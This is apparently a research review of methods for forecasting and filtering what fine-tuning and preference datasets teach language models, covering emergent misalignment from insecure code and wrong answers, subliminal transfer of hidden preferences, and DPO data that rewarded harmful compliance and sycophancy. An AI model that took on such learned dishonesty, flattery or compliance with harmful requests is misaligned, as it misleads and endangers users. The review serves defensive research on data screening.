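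A small part of each dataset caused much of the harm. Training on only the top 10–20% of rows could make a model substantially more evil than training on the whole mixture. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report an evil score of about 1% with the full dataset and about 10% with the selected rows. A dataset can therefore look nearly harmless in a behavioral test even though some of its rows would cause a serious problem without the others to dilute them.

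No score was best in every case. Concept Influence was best at ranking rows for evil in Qwen, on all four datasets. For sycophancy in the same model, projection difference was best on the opinions and medical advice datasets. Kowal and colleagues suggest that Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic, at about 5%, so subtracting its own answer separated the rows that would add sycophancy from those that matched its existing behavior. In Llama, all the scores based on a direction beat ordinary influence functions, and even the vector filter worked well. Insecure code caused no misalignment in Llama, so a prediction of harm from that dataset would have been wrong whichever score it was based on.

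The comparison also favored the gradient scores by using the fine-tuned model, which a forecaster wouldn't have. To compute Concept Influence, Kowal and colleagues sampled answers from the fine-tuned model, picked the ones the judge had rated most evil, and averaged their gradients. The vector filter and projection difference used only the original model. The experiment therefore shows that gradients are a good way to find the rows responsible once a model has gone wrong, but not that Concept Influence forecasts better than projection. Kowal and colleagues leave a systematic comparison between original and fine-tuned models to future work.

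The scores also differ greatly in how long they take to compute. For 1,000 rows, the vector filter took 57 seconds, projection difference 142 and Concept Influence 1,170. The last figure excludes the time spent inverting the approximate Hessian. Projection difference is slower than the vector filter because the model has to write an answer to every prompt. At these rates, a dataset the size of Tulu 3 would take about 15 hours, 37 hours and 13 days respectively. Gradient methods can be faster. Reddy and colleagues processed all of Tulu 3 in about an hour on eight H100 chips by ignoring curvature and using only the last four transformer blocks.

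Kowal and colleagues then moved from planted flaws to a real dataset, the English part of OpenAssistant Conversations (OASST1). Volunteers wrote the conversations, and 2–3% of the data is toxic. They trained Qwen2-7B-Base because the newer Qwen2.5 already followed instructions too well for the dataset to teach it much. Training on the full dataset raised the model's score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. The vector filter, the crudest of the scoring methods, gave the best result. Training on only the 5% of rows it ranked safest gave the same benchmark score of 67 and an evil score of 0.8.

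This is encouraging for a developer who wants a filter that needs little compute, but the harm was small to begin with. Some of the improvement may also have come from training on less data, since a lightly trained model should stay closer to its original score of 0.5. The 0.8 figure was the best among several methods and many dataset sizes, so a developer who chose the method and size in advance should expect a weaker result.

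### What wrong maths answers teach

The scores that take little compute had the most trouble with the arithmetic mistakes, and the gradient scores did better. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The flawed solution doubles 48 instead of halving it and gets a total of 144 clips instead of 72. Training on such solutions makes models more evil, even though nothing in them is malicious. The vector filter for evil sometimes failed completely to find the flawed rows, and projection difference was less reliable than even ordinary influence functions.

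One explanation is that both low-compute scores leave out *M*. According to the derivation, if training on bad arithmetic changes a model's answers about revenge, it does so through *M*. Another is that the projection was sound but used the wrong trait, since bad arithmetic might teach something other than evil.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) had a model write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports, then rewrite them three times to make them worse. They sorted the results into five levels of wrongness. An answer at the mildest level might put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while one at the most extreme might have it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level separately. Fine-tuning on the mildest mathematical errors led to misaligned answers on 4% of unrelated questions, compared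 with over 60% for the most extreme. General capability fell only slightly.

The more strongly the original model disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured disbelief by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to the wrong and right answers to a multiple-choice question. The correlation with misalignment was above 0.8 in all four subjects. This measure uses only the original model, so it could forecast misalignment before training, although someone has to supply the correct answers. Each subject has only five levels of wrongness, so the correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Disbelief and wrongness also rise together by design, so it is hard to tell which one matters.

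Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also varied how the same false claim was presented. For each of 12 facts, such as the result of the Brexit referendum, they generated two sets of false answers. For one set, they instructed the model writing the answers to assert the false claim and never admit that it was false. For the other, they gave the model a coherent account of a world in which the claim was true. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning, leaving only the questions and answers. Answers written from the coherent account caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

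A probe of the fine-tuned models' activations suggested why. Among the models trained on bare assertions, those that still represented the true fact as true were the most misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 when Villegas-Suarez and colleagues left out one outlier, a fact about Pluto. All the models stated the falsehood, but they differed in whether they had also come to represent it as true. The data seems to teach a model to say things it represents as false. This fits the persona hypothesis, since a character who says the Eiffel Tower is in the Gulf of Mexico is more likely to be lying than mistaken.

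If so, a direction for dishonesty should do better on wrong answers than a direction for evil, and it partly does. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues projected their 20 datasets onto eight persona vectors before any fine-tuning. Within each subject, the projections onto dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism all rose with the level of wrongness, and the median rank correlation for dishonesty was 0.80. But across all 20 datasets, the correlation between the dishonesty projection and actual misalignment was only 0.05. Each subject has its own baseline; the sports answers, for example, stayed below zero on dishonesty no matter how wrong they were. A developer could use this projection to compare two versions of the same dataset but couldn't set one threshold for all datasets.

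Machiavellianism did much better across the 20 datasets, with a correlation of 0.78, and overconfidence reached 0.55. But nobody had picked Machiavellianism beforehand, and the best of eight directions will often look good by chance. The Machiavellianism direction would be worth testing on new subjects.

The persona vectors also failed to distinguish the two ways of presenting a false fact. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues subtracted the projection of a matching set of true answers. This is close to a projection difference, because the original model would mostly give the true answer itself. Both false sets scored higher than the true answers on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, by similar amounts, even though one caused more misalignment. Of the eight traits, only sycophancy separated the two sets for every fact they checked individually. They suspect this was because of their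 instruction to assert the claim without qualification, and they wouldn't expect sycophancy to separate data written another way.

### Starting from a known behavior

A researcher who doesn't know which trait to look for can build the direction from a behavior that has already appeared. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, applies this idea to OLMo 2 7B. The developers of this open model released checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning with direct preference optimization (DPO). Both checkpoints refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the earlier checkpoint still refused, but the later one complied in 95 of 100 samples.

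Xiao and Aranguri found 150 prompts that produced this change. For each prompt, they ran both checkpoints' answers through the earlier checkpoint and subtracted the refusal's activations from the harmful answer's. They averaged these differences to get a direction. Steering the earlier checkpoint with this direction produced harmful answers when the prompt included a formatting request and almost none when it didn't, so the direction captured the specific behavior rather than harmfulness in general.

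They then scored all 378,000 training pairs. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the accepted answer's and took the cosine similarity between this difference and the direction. This method is similar to projection difference, but it uses the rejected answer in place of the model's own. In most of the top-ranked pairs, the request was harmful or explicit, the accepted answer complied, and the rejected one refused. These requests often included detailed instructions about format and tone.

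Deleting the top 30,000 pairs and repeating the DPO training cut the harmful behavior by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs cut it by 78% but made the model slightly worse at arithmetic. Xiao and Aranguri also counted how often each of the 20 language models that wrote the answers appeared in the top pairs. Dropping every pair that involved the four most frequent models cut the behavior by 84%. But different ranking methods gave different sets of four, so this figure may be partly due to having several attempts.

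With 30,000 pairs deleted, the activation-based ranking reduced the behavior more than a gradient method or a language model judging toxicity did. Both alternatives did better at the smallest number of deletions tested. Computing for the whole dataset cost about $30 with activations, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge.

The method needs a trained checkpoint and a known failure, so it can help repair a dataset but couldn't have predicted the effect of fine-tuning on it. Once the direction has been found, a developer could use it to screen the next dataset for the same problem. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) cites a related approach by Minegishi and colleagues, which filters fine-tuning data by its closeness to toxic sparse autoencoder latents.

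A ranking of rows also doesn't show what the dataset teaches as a whole, so a forecast has to combine all the rows. *Where do LLM values come from* (2026) points out that every ranking has a first and a last row. In OLMo's data, the lowest-ranked pairs taught the opposite of the highest-ranked ones, since the accepted answer refused and the rejected one complied. The ranking doesn't explain why the model learned from the top pairs and not the bottom ones.

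### Tests on other models and traits

*Where do LLM values come from* combines the scores of individual examples by averaging them. It covers 265 values, from age-appropriateness to luxury, in Llama, Gemma and OLMo models. For supervised fine-tuning, the researchers averaged the projection difference over the dataset for each value. For DPO, they averaged the difference between the accepted and rejected answers. They then checked whether the values with the highest averages rose the most after training.

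The correlations were mostly positive, but the researchers call the results "somewhat inconclusive". Many values moved together because the model had become more or less willing to refuse requests, so a forecast could do well by predicting that one change. A separate text-embedding model, which represents a text's meaning without using the fine-tuned model's activations, did better than activations on supervised fine-tuning, but activations did better on DPO and on narrow datasets. For example, embeddings failed on a dataset of buggy code whose prompts looked like ordinary programming, while activations gave a moderate correlation. Scoring only 1% of the rows gave much the same forecasts as scoring them all, so the method takes little compute to try.

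The averages were also hard to interpret individually, because the vectors for different values may share a large generic component that almost any dataset would project onto. If a dataset averages 5 on honesty and 4 on luxury, it doesn't follow that both will rise, so the researchers assume only that honesty should rise more than luxury. To predict whether one particular trait will increase, a developer has to compare the dataset with others whose effects are already known, which means fine-tuning on some of those first.

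The most instructive failure was on HH-Harmless, a preference dataset designed to reduce harm. The accepted answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the score predicted a safer model, but the model became less safe. Before fine-tuning, its own answers had been safer than either. As an example with invented numbers, if the rejected answer projects to 5 on harmfulness, the accepted answer to 3 and the model's own answer to 1, then accepted minus rejected is −2, which predicts less harm, while accepted minus own is +2, which predicts more. Comparing with the model's own answer would have predicted the right direction here, which is a good argument for projection difference over scores that use only the dataset.

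A more favorable test used ordinary instruction data, which can weaken a model's refusals even if no row is harmful. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models fine-tuned on such data could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but complied more with both. The researchers built a compliance direction by subtracting the activations of refusals from those of harmful answers to the same prompts. Before training, they scored each row of two public datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, by how far it shifted the model along that direction. In three models from the Llama and Qwen families, fine-tuning on high-scoring rows damaged safety significantly, while fine-tuning on low-scoring rows largely preserved it.

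Zhang and colleagues also designed a rule that automatically chooses the layer where the gap between compliant and refusing answers along the direction is largest relative to the variation within each group. The rule uses only the reference answers, so a forecaster can apply it without seeing any results. The risky rows tended to have longer answers, so it would be useful to know how well length alone would have ranked them.

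A different method with the same name, *DataShield* (2026), combines safety directions from three models and uses them to screen data for four target models. It can remove whole training examples or exclude only the risky segments of an answer from the loss. Both versions reduced harmful behavior more than rival filters did, but they left the models slightly less useful than ordinary fine-tuning on all the data did. If this holds up, developers might not need to build new directions for every model whose data they screen.

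The clearest failure is in Rosser and Lee's *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026). They first tested their methods on a case with a known answer. They mixed 6,000 rows of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, then deleted the 6,000 rows that each method ranked worst. Their probe ranks rows as a vector filter does, using a direction trained to separate answers that show a behavior from answers that don't. The activation method compares the model before and after fine-tuning.

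| Method of choosing rows | Risky rows deleted | Harmless rows deleted | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None deleted | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |

The probe removed most of the misalignment even though it missed nearly a quarter of the risky rows. Filtering with influence functions removed more risky rows than the activation method did but left twice as much misalignment, so the rows must differ in how much harm they do. A judge that read the text did best, which is unsurprising when the bad advice is obvious. Chen and colleagues also tested a filter that used their forecaster's signals to choose which rows to delete.

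Rosser and Lee then studied seven behaviors that OLMo 3 seemed to acquire when its developers trained it to be an assistant. These included using bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal, refusing harmful requests and telling users that their feelings are valid. They reproduced a small version of that training, using LoRA and about 25,000 rows, and deleted the 10% or 25% of rows that each method ranked highest. Refusal was the only behavior for which this clearly worked better than deleting rows at random. About 0.2% of the rows combined the word "valid" with a word like "feelings" or "concern", but deleting the top 10% didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often. Removing every bold marker from the data didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text.

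Deleting the rows that the probe ranked highest for references to ethical frameworks reduced those references, but probably only because the retrained model had learned little about acting as an assistant. It also scored like the untrained model on every other behavior. Anyone who tests a filter should check that the retrained model has still learned its intended task.

Rosser and Lee suspect that most of these behaviors belong to an assistant character that the model had already learned, and that almost any assistant training brings out that character as a whole. Their evidence is that most of the behaviors still appeared when they trained the model on coding problems alone. Refusal did not, but it returned when they added the rows that their probe and judge had ranked highest for refusal to the coding data. Refusal therefore seems to depend on particular rows, which is the assumption behind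 the scores, while the other behaviors can come from rows with no visible connection to them.

Their experiment used a small sample of the data and one model family, and the explanation remains a hypothesis. If it is right, filtering should work better on a model that hasn't yet learned the assistant character. Rosser and Lee repeated the test for two of the behaviors, starting from an earlier checkpoint trained on much less assistant-like text. Filtering was somewhat more effective there, especially for the behavior of telling users that their feelings are valid.

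## Finding what a preference dataset will teach

Projection scores measure traits that a researcher has already named. Preference data requires a broader search, because each entry contains a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer, but no reason for the choice. Training can reward anything that tends to distinguish the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

The nonprofit Ai2 (2026) used Dolci, a preference dataset of 259,922 pairs of answers, to train its open model OLMo 3. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one pair in which the prompt asks which dataset would suit an image segmentation project. The rejected answer is the single word "coco". The chosen one gives the same answer in bold and adds a list of reasons. A model trained on this pair might learn to explain itself, to write more, to use bold text or to recall facts about well-known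 datasets. In another pair, a user complains that nobody will say what a photon is. The rejected answer offers a definition, while the chosen one begins by telling the user that the concern is "profoundly valid".

Bhalla and colleagues try to find such lessons before training. They use a sparse autoencoder to list the concepts on which chosen and rejected answers differ, and treat each difference as a hypothesis about what the model will learn. *SparseRM* (2025) had also picked out latents that separate the two kinds of answer, but used them to build a model that scores answers rather than to predict what training would teach.

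### Why training reweights the original model

Preference training looks for a model *π* that earns a high reward *r* without moving far from the original model *π*₀. It maximizes

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *β* KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀),

where *x* is the prompt and *y* the answer. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities of answers have moved, and *β* sets the penalty for moving them. The best solution is

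*π*\*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *π*₀(*y* | *x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*).

This is called an exponential tilt. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another increases the reward and the penalty by the same amount. This happens when the logarithm of *π*/*π*₀ differs between the two answers by their difference in reward divided by *β*. Undoing the logarithm gives the exponential.

Suppose the original model gives a plain answer 80% of the time and a flattering one 20% of the time, the flattering one earns 1 more point of reward, and *β* is 0.5. The weight of the flattering answer grows by a factor of *e*², or about 7.4, from 0.2 to 1.48, while the plain answer stays at 0.8. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the flattering answer a probability of 65%. An answer the original model never gives would still have a probability of zero.

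People usually want several things from an answer, and a single reward combines them all. Bhalla and colleagues treat the reward as a set of classifiers, with *c*ᵢ as the score for concept *i*. In logarithms, the tilt becomes a sum:

log *π*\*(*y* | *x*) = log *π*₀(*y* | *x*) + (1/*β*) Σ log *c*ᵢ(*x*, *y*) + *K*(*x*),

where *K*(*x*) only rescales the probabilities. Each concept adds its own term, including concepts that nobody meant to reward. If flattery contributes 0.5 to the reward and *β* is 0.5, it multiplies the weight of every flattering answer by *e*, about 2.7, whatever else the answer contains.

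This split assumes that the concepts are statistically independent, which they often aren't. Suppose 30% of answers contain bold text and 30% contain tables. If the two were independent, 9% of answers would contain both, but if nearly every table has bold headings, close to 30% will. You then can't tell from the preference labels whether raters liked the bold text or the tables, and removing one term from the reward also changes the effect of the other.

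The reward can come from a separate model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes the usual kind, a language model with a single number as its output, which learns to score preferred answers above less preferred ones. DPO does without this model by solving the tilt formula for the reward, which gives *β* log(*π*/*π*₀) plus a constant for each prompt. It then trains the model to make this quantity higher for the chosen answer *y*⁺ than for the rejected answer *y*⁻, using the loss

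−log *σ*(*β*[log *π*(*y*⁺ | *x*)/*π*₀(*y*⁺ | *x*) − log *π*(*y*⁻ | *x*)/*π*₀(*y*⁻ | *x*)]).

Here *σ* is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A real run may stop short of the optimum, but the formula suggests that a concept more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones probably has a positive term in the reward, so the trained model should show more of it.

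### From pairs of answers to hypotheses

Bhalla and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training. They trained an SAE with about 65,000 latents on its activations and ran it over both answers in every Dolci pair. Because an SAE often splits one behavior among many narrow latents, they combined latents that tend to be active on the same texts into 814 groups.

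They also sorted the pairs into 512 clusters by subject, using each group's total activity across both answers, which does not depend on which answer was chosen. Clustering the pairs by the difference between chosen and rejected answers would have made a later test for that difference circular.

Next, they scored each pair on each group of latents. A latent counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen answer but not in the rejected one, −1 for the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The pair's score, *u*, is the average over the group. For every combination of a cluster and a group, they compared the mean score inside the cluster with the mean outside it, using Welch's two-sample statistic:

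*z* = (*ū*_in − *ū*_out) / √(*s*²_in/*n*_in + *s*²_out/*n*_out).

The *s*² terms are variances and the *n* terms are numbers of pairs. In an invented example, a cluster contains 400 pairs about illegal requests, and the scores are for a group of latents for refusing. The mean score is −0.10 in the cluster and −0.02 in the other pairs, which number about 246,000, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both. The difference is −0.08 and *z* is −5.3. Raters, or the models standing in for them, favored refusals less in this cluster than elsewhere, so the hypothesis is that training will make the model refuse fewer such requests.

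Comparing a cluster with the rest of the dataset corrects for general differences, such as chosen answers being longer and so activating more latents. But it also cancels out any preference that is equally strong in every cluster, even though the model would learn that preference too.

A second version of the method starts from the prompts. It clusters the latents that are active on prompts, selects the pairs whose prompts activate a cluster most strongly, and looks for what is unusual about the chosen answers in those pairs. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing harmless requests for advice. In both versions, a language model writes a short description of each cluster, and a person reads the examples and decides what behavior to expect.

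### Correcting for many comparisons

Pairing 814 groups with 512 clusters gives 416,768 combinations to test. If none had a real effect, about 20,800 would still pass the conventional 5% threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that would require a *z* of about 5.3 in either direction, so the invented refusal example would only just pass.

Bhalla and colleagues describe their concepts as statistically significant, but they apply neither this correction nor one for the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the findings. Instead, they require at least 10 latents in a group, at least 25 pairs in a cluster, and a difference with the same sign in two halves of the data. The smallest cluster had 28 pairs, so the 25-pair minimum removed nothing. A combination with no real effect would pass the sign check about half the time.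 Bhalla and colleagues also rank combinations by the smaller of the differences in the two halves, which makes the top of the list more reliable than the filters alone would. They acknowledge that pairs with shared topics or templates can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

The remaining candidates are therefore only leads, and only training can show whether they predict anything. The researchers sampled the model's answers to Dolci prompts before and after training it with DPO, and measured how the SAE's latents changed. The first version of the method accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes (*R*² = 0.9), and the version that starts from prompts accounted for 58%.

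The first figure is impressive, but the test favored the method. The prompts came from the training dataset, and the same SAE measured both the forecast and the outcome. The result shows that the model picked up the features of the chosen answers on familiar kinds of prompt, but not that the method can predict its behavior on other kinds.

An experiment in *Where do LLM values come from* gives another reason to be cautious about forecasts based only on the differences between chosen and rejected answers. The researchers trained one copy of an OLMo model on 16,000 preference pairs and another on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. Swapping reverses every difference without changing its size, so such a forecast would predict equal and opposite changes. But the swapped data, which made the model's values safer, produced larger and more predictable changes than the original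 data. The researchers infer that reinforcing the model's existing caution was easier than reversing it.

### Planted traits

Bhalla and colleagues tested their ideas on traits they had planted in the data: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding positions on contested questions, and using the word "goblin" in explanations. For each trait, they replaced about 5% of Dolci's preference pairs with new ones in which only the chosen answer showed the trait. They also rewrote about 5% of the answers for the earlier supervised stage, because the original model didn't show some of the traits at all and preference training can't easily amplify a trait the model lacks. In the goblin experiment, the resulting Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in about half of its answers on a suite of mostly reasoning and mathematics tests.

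Changing 5% of the data was therefore enough to instill a trait, and correcting the training largely prevented this. But the researchers knew each trait before training and built a direction for it from separate examples, so this tested the corrections, not the search. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the company's own account of the work, adds that the search identified the goblins. Neither account describes a search by someone who didn't know which trait to look for, or reports how many false alarms such a search would produce.

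### What Dolci changed

The unaltered Dolci data is a harder test because nobody knew everything it would teach. The table shows the main results for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column gives the best result from the corrections the researchers tried for each behavior. The scores for praise and fan fiction are ratings by a language model on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Behavior | Before DPO | After DPO | After corrected DPO |
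|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers on safety tests | 15.7% | 21.7% | 4.0% |
| Praise for the user's physics question | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Invented links in answers to 100 prompts | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Benchmarks identified from a description | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Features of an odd genre of fan fiction | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

The search found pairs in which the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. Many of these requests used a fictional setting, such as a world without ethics in which the model plays a rogue AI looking for a drug dealer. After DPO, harmful answers also became more common in OLMo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the Tulu 3 preference data. All four models also complied with harmless requests more often, so they had become more compliant overall. *Where do LLM values come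 from* independently found that OLMo 3 became safer during supervised fine-tuning and then less safe during DPO.

It is less clear whether the team forecast the rise in harmful answers. Bhalla and colleagues present it as confirming a prediction. Ai2 writes that the team predicted some behavioral changes before a full training run, but describes this one as a regression that the team observed and traced back to the data. Researchers also already knew to test for this behavior.

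The order of events is better documented for sycophancy. Goodfire expected DPO to make the model more sycophantic overall, but a suite of 15 tests showed little change. Sycophancy had increased in one narrow context, when users asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics. Goodfire reports finding this after the general tests, so it doesn't appear to have predicted the narrow effect before training. The data would have supported a better forecast, since the researchers found few clearly sycophantic answers in it outside the physics cluster.

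Heavy formatting was already a well-known side effect of preference training, so a developer would have expected it without the method. The method found it in Dolci, and DPO did increase the model's use of bold text, em dashes, emoji, horizontal rules and tables. This shows that the method can recover a known effect, but the paper doesn't record a forecast made before the run.

The fan fiction is a better example of discovery. In these stories, characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The chosen answers contained the scene, while the rejected ones were polite refusals. Ai2 notes that the analysis revealed this shift without anyone first defining the behavior, and a developer would probably not have thought to test for it. The invented links are a more practical finding. After DPO, the model gave many more links to users who asked for resources on sensitive topics,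 and most of the links did not work.

Goodfire's online viewer for Dolci uses only signals that exist before preference training, so all of these hypotheses could have been forecasts. But the published accounts don't include a list of hypotheses that the researchers fixed before they saw the trained model, or a count of the flagged features that led to no change in behavior. The narrow behaviors in the table come from what Bhalla and colleagues call their "most interesting and egregious" results, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. Some predictions must have missed, because the version that starts from prompts left 42% of the variation unexplained. The researchers note that its clusters often contain only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

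### Testing the hypotheses by correcting the training

If a hypothesis is right, removing the suspected signal should prevent the change. Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways of doing this. Filtering deletes the relevant pairs or tokens. Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts and drops it afterward, much as explicitly asking for insecure code prevented emergent misalignment. Steering adds the concept's direction to the activations during training, so that the model doesn't need to learn it. Reward correction subtracts the concept's score *s* from the reward, which in DPO changes the loss to

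−log *σ*(*β*Δ + *λ*[*s*(*y*⁺) − *s*(*y*⁻)]),

where Δ is the difference in square brackets in the ordinary DPO loss and *λ* sets the strength of the correction. Suppose *β*Δ is 0, as it is at the start of training. The pair then pushes the model with a weight of 0.5. If the chosen answer is more flattering and the correction adds 2, the weight falls to 0.12, so the model learns about a quarter as much from that pair.

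The results for safety support the hypothesis well. The researchers built a refusal direction and deleted the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer projected onto it most strongly relative to the chosen one. In all four models, this brought the rate of harmful answers down to or below its level before DPO. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the rate fell from 21.7% to 15.6%, while accuracy on reasoning tests hardly changed. The experiment has no comparison with deleting 5% of pairs at random, though random deletion would probably do little. It supports the claim about what the data taught more than the SAE, because the ranking used an ordinary direction for a known behavior.

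Reward correction went further and reduced harmful answers to between 0.3% and 4.0%. But it made three of the four models refuse more harmless requests than they had before DPO. These figures also come from the best settings the researchers tried. Inoculation prompts gave no consistent improvement in safety. For the 70-billion-parameter model, applying steering to the chosen answers lowered harmful answers only from 19.7% to 17.9%, but applying it to the rejected answers lowered them to 8.8%.

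The formatting experiments tested the independence assumption, and it failed. When the researchers corrected for one feature, such as bold text, the others usually declined as well. A developer who tries to reduce emoji may therefore also lose some useful tables. Corrections that used SAE latents were more specific but weaker, perhaps because the SAE divides bold text among several latents and the researchers used only one.

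The corrections mostly failed on the narrow behaviors. Deleting the fan-fiction cluster left the score at 3.91, compared with 3.87 after ordinary DPO, and deleting the cluster about datasets left benchmark recognition at 28%, compared with 25%. The method had identified behaviors that did increase, but the deleted pairs can't have been the main cause. Bhalla and colleagues later found a much larger cluster of similar fan fiction in the data for OLMo's supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that the model had already learned the genre from that data, and that other preference pairs amplified it by rewarding fan fiction in general.

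## Data whose text gives no sign of what it will teach

A developer who opened the right Dolci pairs could see the bold text and the fan fiction, but other datasets change a model in ways that nobody could find by reading them. In the best-known experiment, researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it only to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a second copy of the model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, the answer is often cats. Alex Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026.

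Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, produced the effect without numbers, using lists of colors, names and minerals, and summaries of news stories. The summaries passed on a love of whales almost every time but never a love of giraffes. The paper also restates a theorem by Cloud and colleagues. If the teacher and student share their starting weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's output, whatever its topic, moves the student's weights toward the teacher's. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the move will be large enough to change behavior.

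Subliminal data is the hardest test for internal methods. When the problem with the bad rows is visible in their text, a language model that reads them may do as well as any internal signal, as Rosser and Lee's judge did with risky financial advice. Reading fails on subliminal data. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) gave samples of the number lists to GPT-5.4-mini and had it guess the teacher's instructions over many rounds, with a score for each guess. It didn't name the animal in any of 20 runs. An internal method that succeeds on such data must be using something a reader can't get from the text.

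### Manipulating Data Features

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, propose a forecast that needs no direction for the trait. Their method, Manipulating Data Features, runs the original model over each training row *x*ᵢ and records the activation *h* at the row's final token. It then averages these activations over the *n* rows:

*m* = (1/*n*) Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ).

Next, the researchers ask the original model the test questions while adding a multiple of this average to its activations *a*:

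*a*′ = *a* + *αm*.

They do this at every layer, using that layer's own average. They hope that averaging cancels what is peculiar to each row and keeps what the rows share, including a trace of the teacher's preference. The model's answers are the forecast. To forecast a preference for pandas, for example, they ask the model for its favorite animal in several phrasings, sample ten answers to each, and count those that mention pandas.

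This is steering without the subtraction used to build a persona vector. Suppose the average activation is (5, 0.2, 1) for lists from a panda-loving teacher and (5, 0.1, 1) for ordinary lists. Only the 0.1 difference in the second entry reflects the teacher's love of pandas. Adding the whole first average mostly pushes the model toward whatever number lists have in common, which could also change its answers about animals.

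### Forecasts beside outcomes

The main tests used Qwen3-14B. Four datasets came from teachers with a hidden preference. The panda dataset contains lists of numbers, and the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan and New York datasets contain short answers to ordinary instructions, such as "AAB" in reply to a request for a rhyme scheme. Wang, Xu and colleagues also tested another four datasets for their effect on safety. Two contain 100 harmless instructions each, and two contain 6,000 coding examples each. The table gives the share of answers that mention the preferred thing for the first four datasets, and the share of unsafe answers to 200 attack prompts for the other four.

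| Training data | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Instructions on safety topics | 40.75% | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Instructions on other topics | 40.75% | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 40.75% | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 40.75% | 44.85% | 45.40% |

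The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom are close. The forecast for Reagan is in the right direction, but it was for a rise of about 13 points and the actual rise was 89. The forecast for pandas in Qwen2.5-32B is also too low, at 23.2% compared with an actual 63.4%.

The method predicted that fine-tuning on the biased data would make Qwen3-14B name New York more often, but the model named it less often. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also lowered the rate, to 0.8%, so most of the drop came from fine-tuning itself rather than from the bias. The rate was slightly higher with the biased data than with the ordinary data. The method may therefore have detected the teacher's bias but missed the much larger effect of any fine-tuning of this kind. A developer who relied on the forecast would still have expected the model to name New York more often.

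On the safety datasets, the method correctly predicted that all four would make the model less safe, but it got the order largely wrong. Its forecasts of damage were highest for the two instruction datasets, but the two code datasets did more. The rank correlation between forecasts and outcomes is −0.6. With only four points, a random ordering would do at least this badly about one time in five, so the result shows no sign of skill but is only weak evidence that the method ranks datasets backwards. The average error was 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for predicting no change at all.

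### How the forecasts were chosen

Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values of *α* from 0 to 8 and say in the main text that they used the best result as the prediction. If "best" means closest to the outcome, nobody could have made these forecasts in advance. Their appendix describes a different rule, which is to take the largest *α* that brings out the trait while the model still writes coherently. A forecaster could apply that rule before training, but selecting for the strongest expression of a trait favors forecasts of an increase and would have trouble predicting a fall like the one for New York.

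For some datasets, the paper reports the results at each value of *α*. For Reagan, no value gave a forecast near the outcome. The forecast was at most 18.8% at *α* = 1 and 21.4% at *α* = 2, and at *α* = 3 the model began to produce nonsense. For the instructions on safety topics, *α* = 1 would have given a forecast of 43.25%, much closer to the outcome than the published one.

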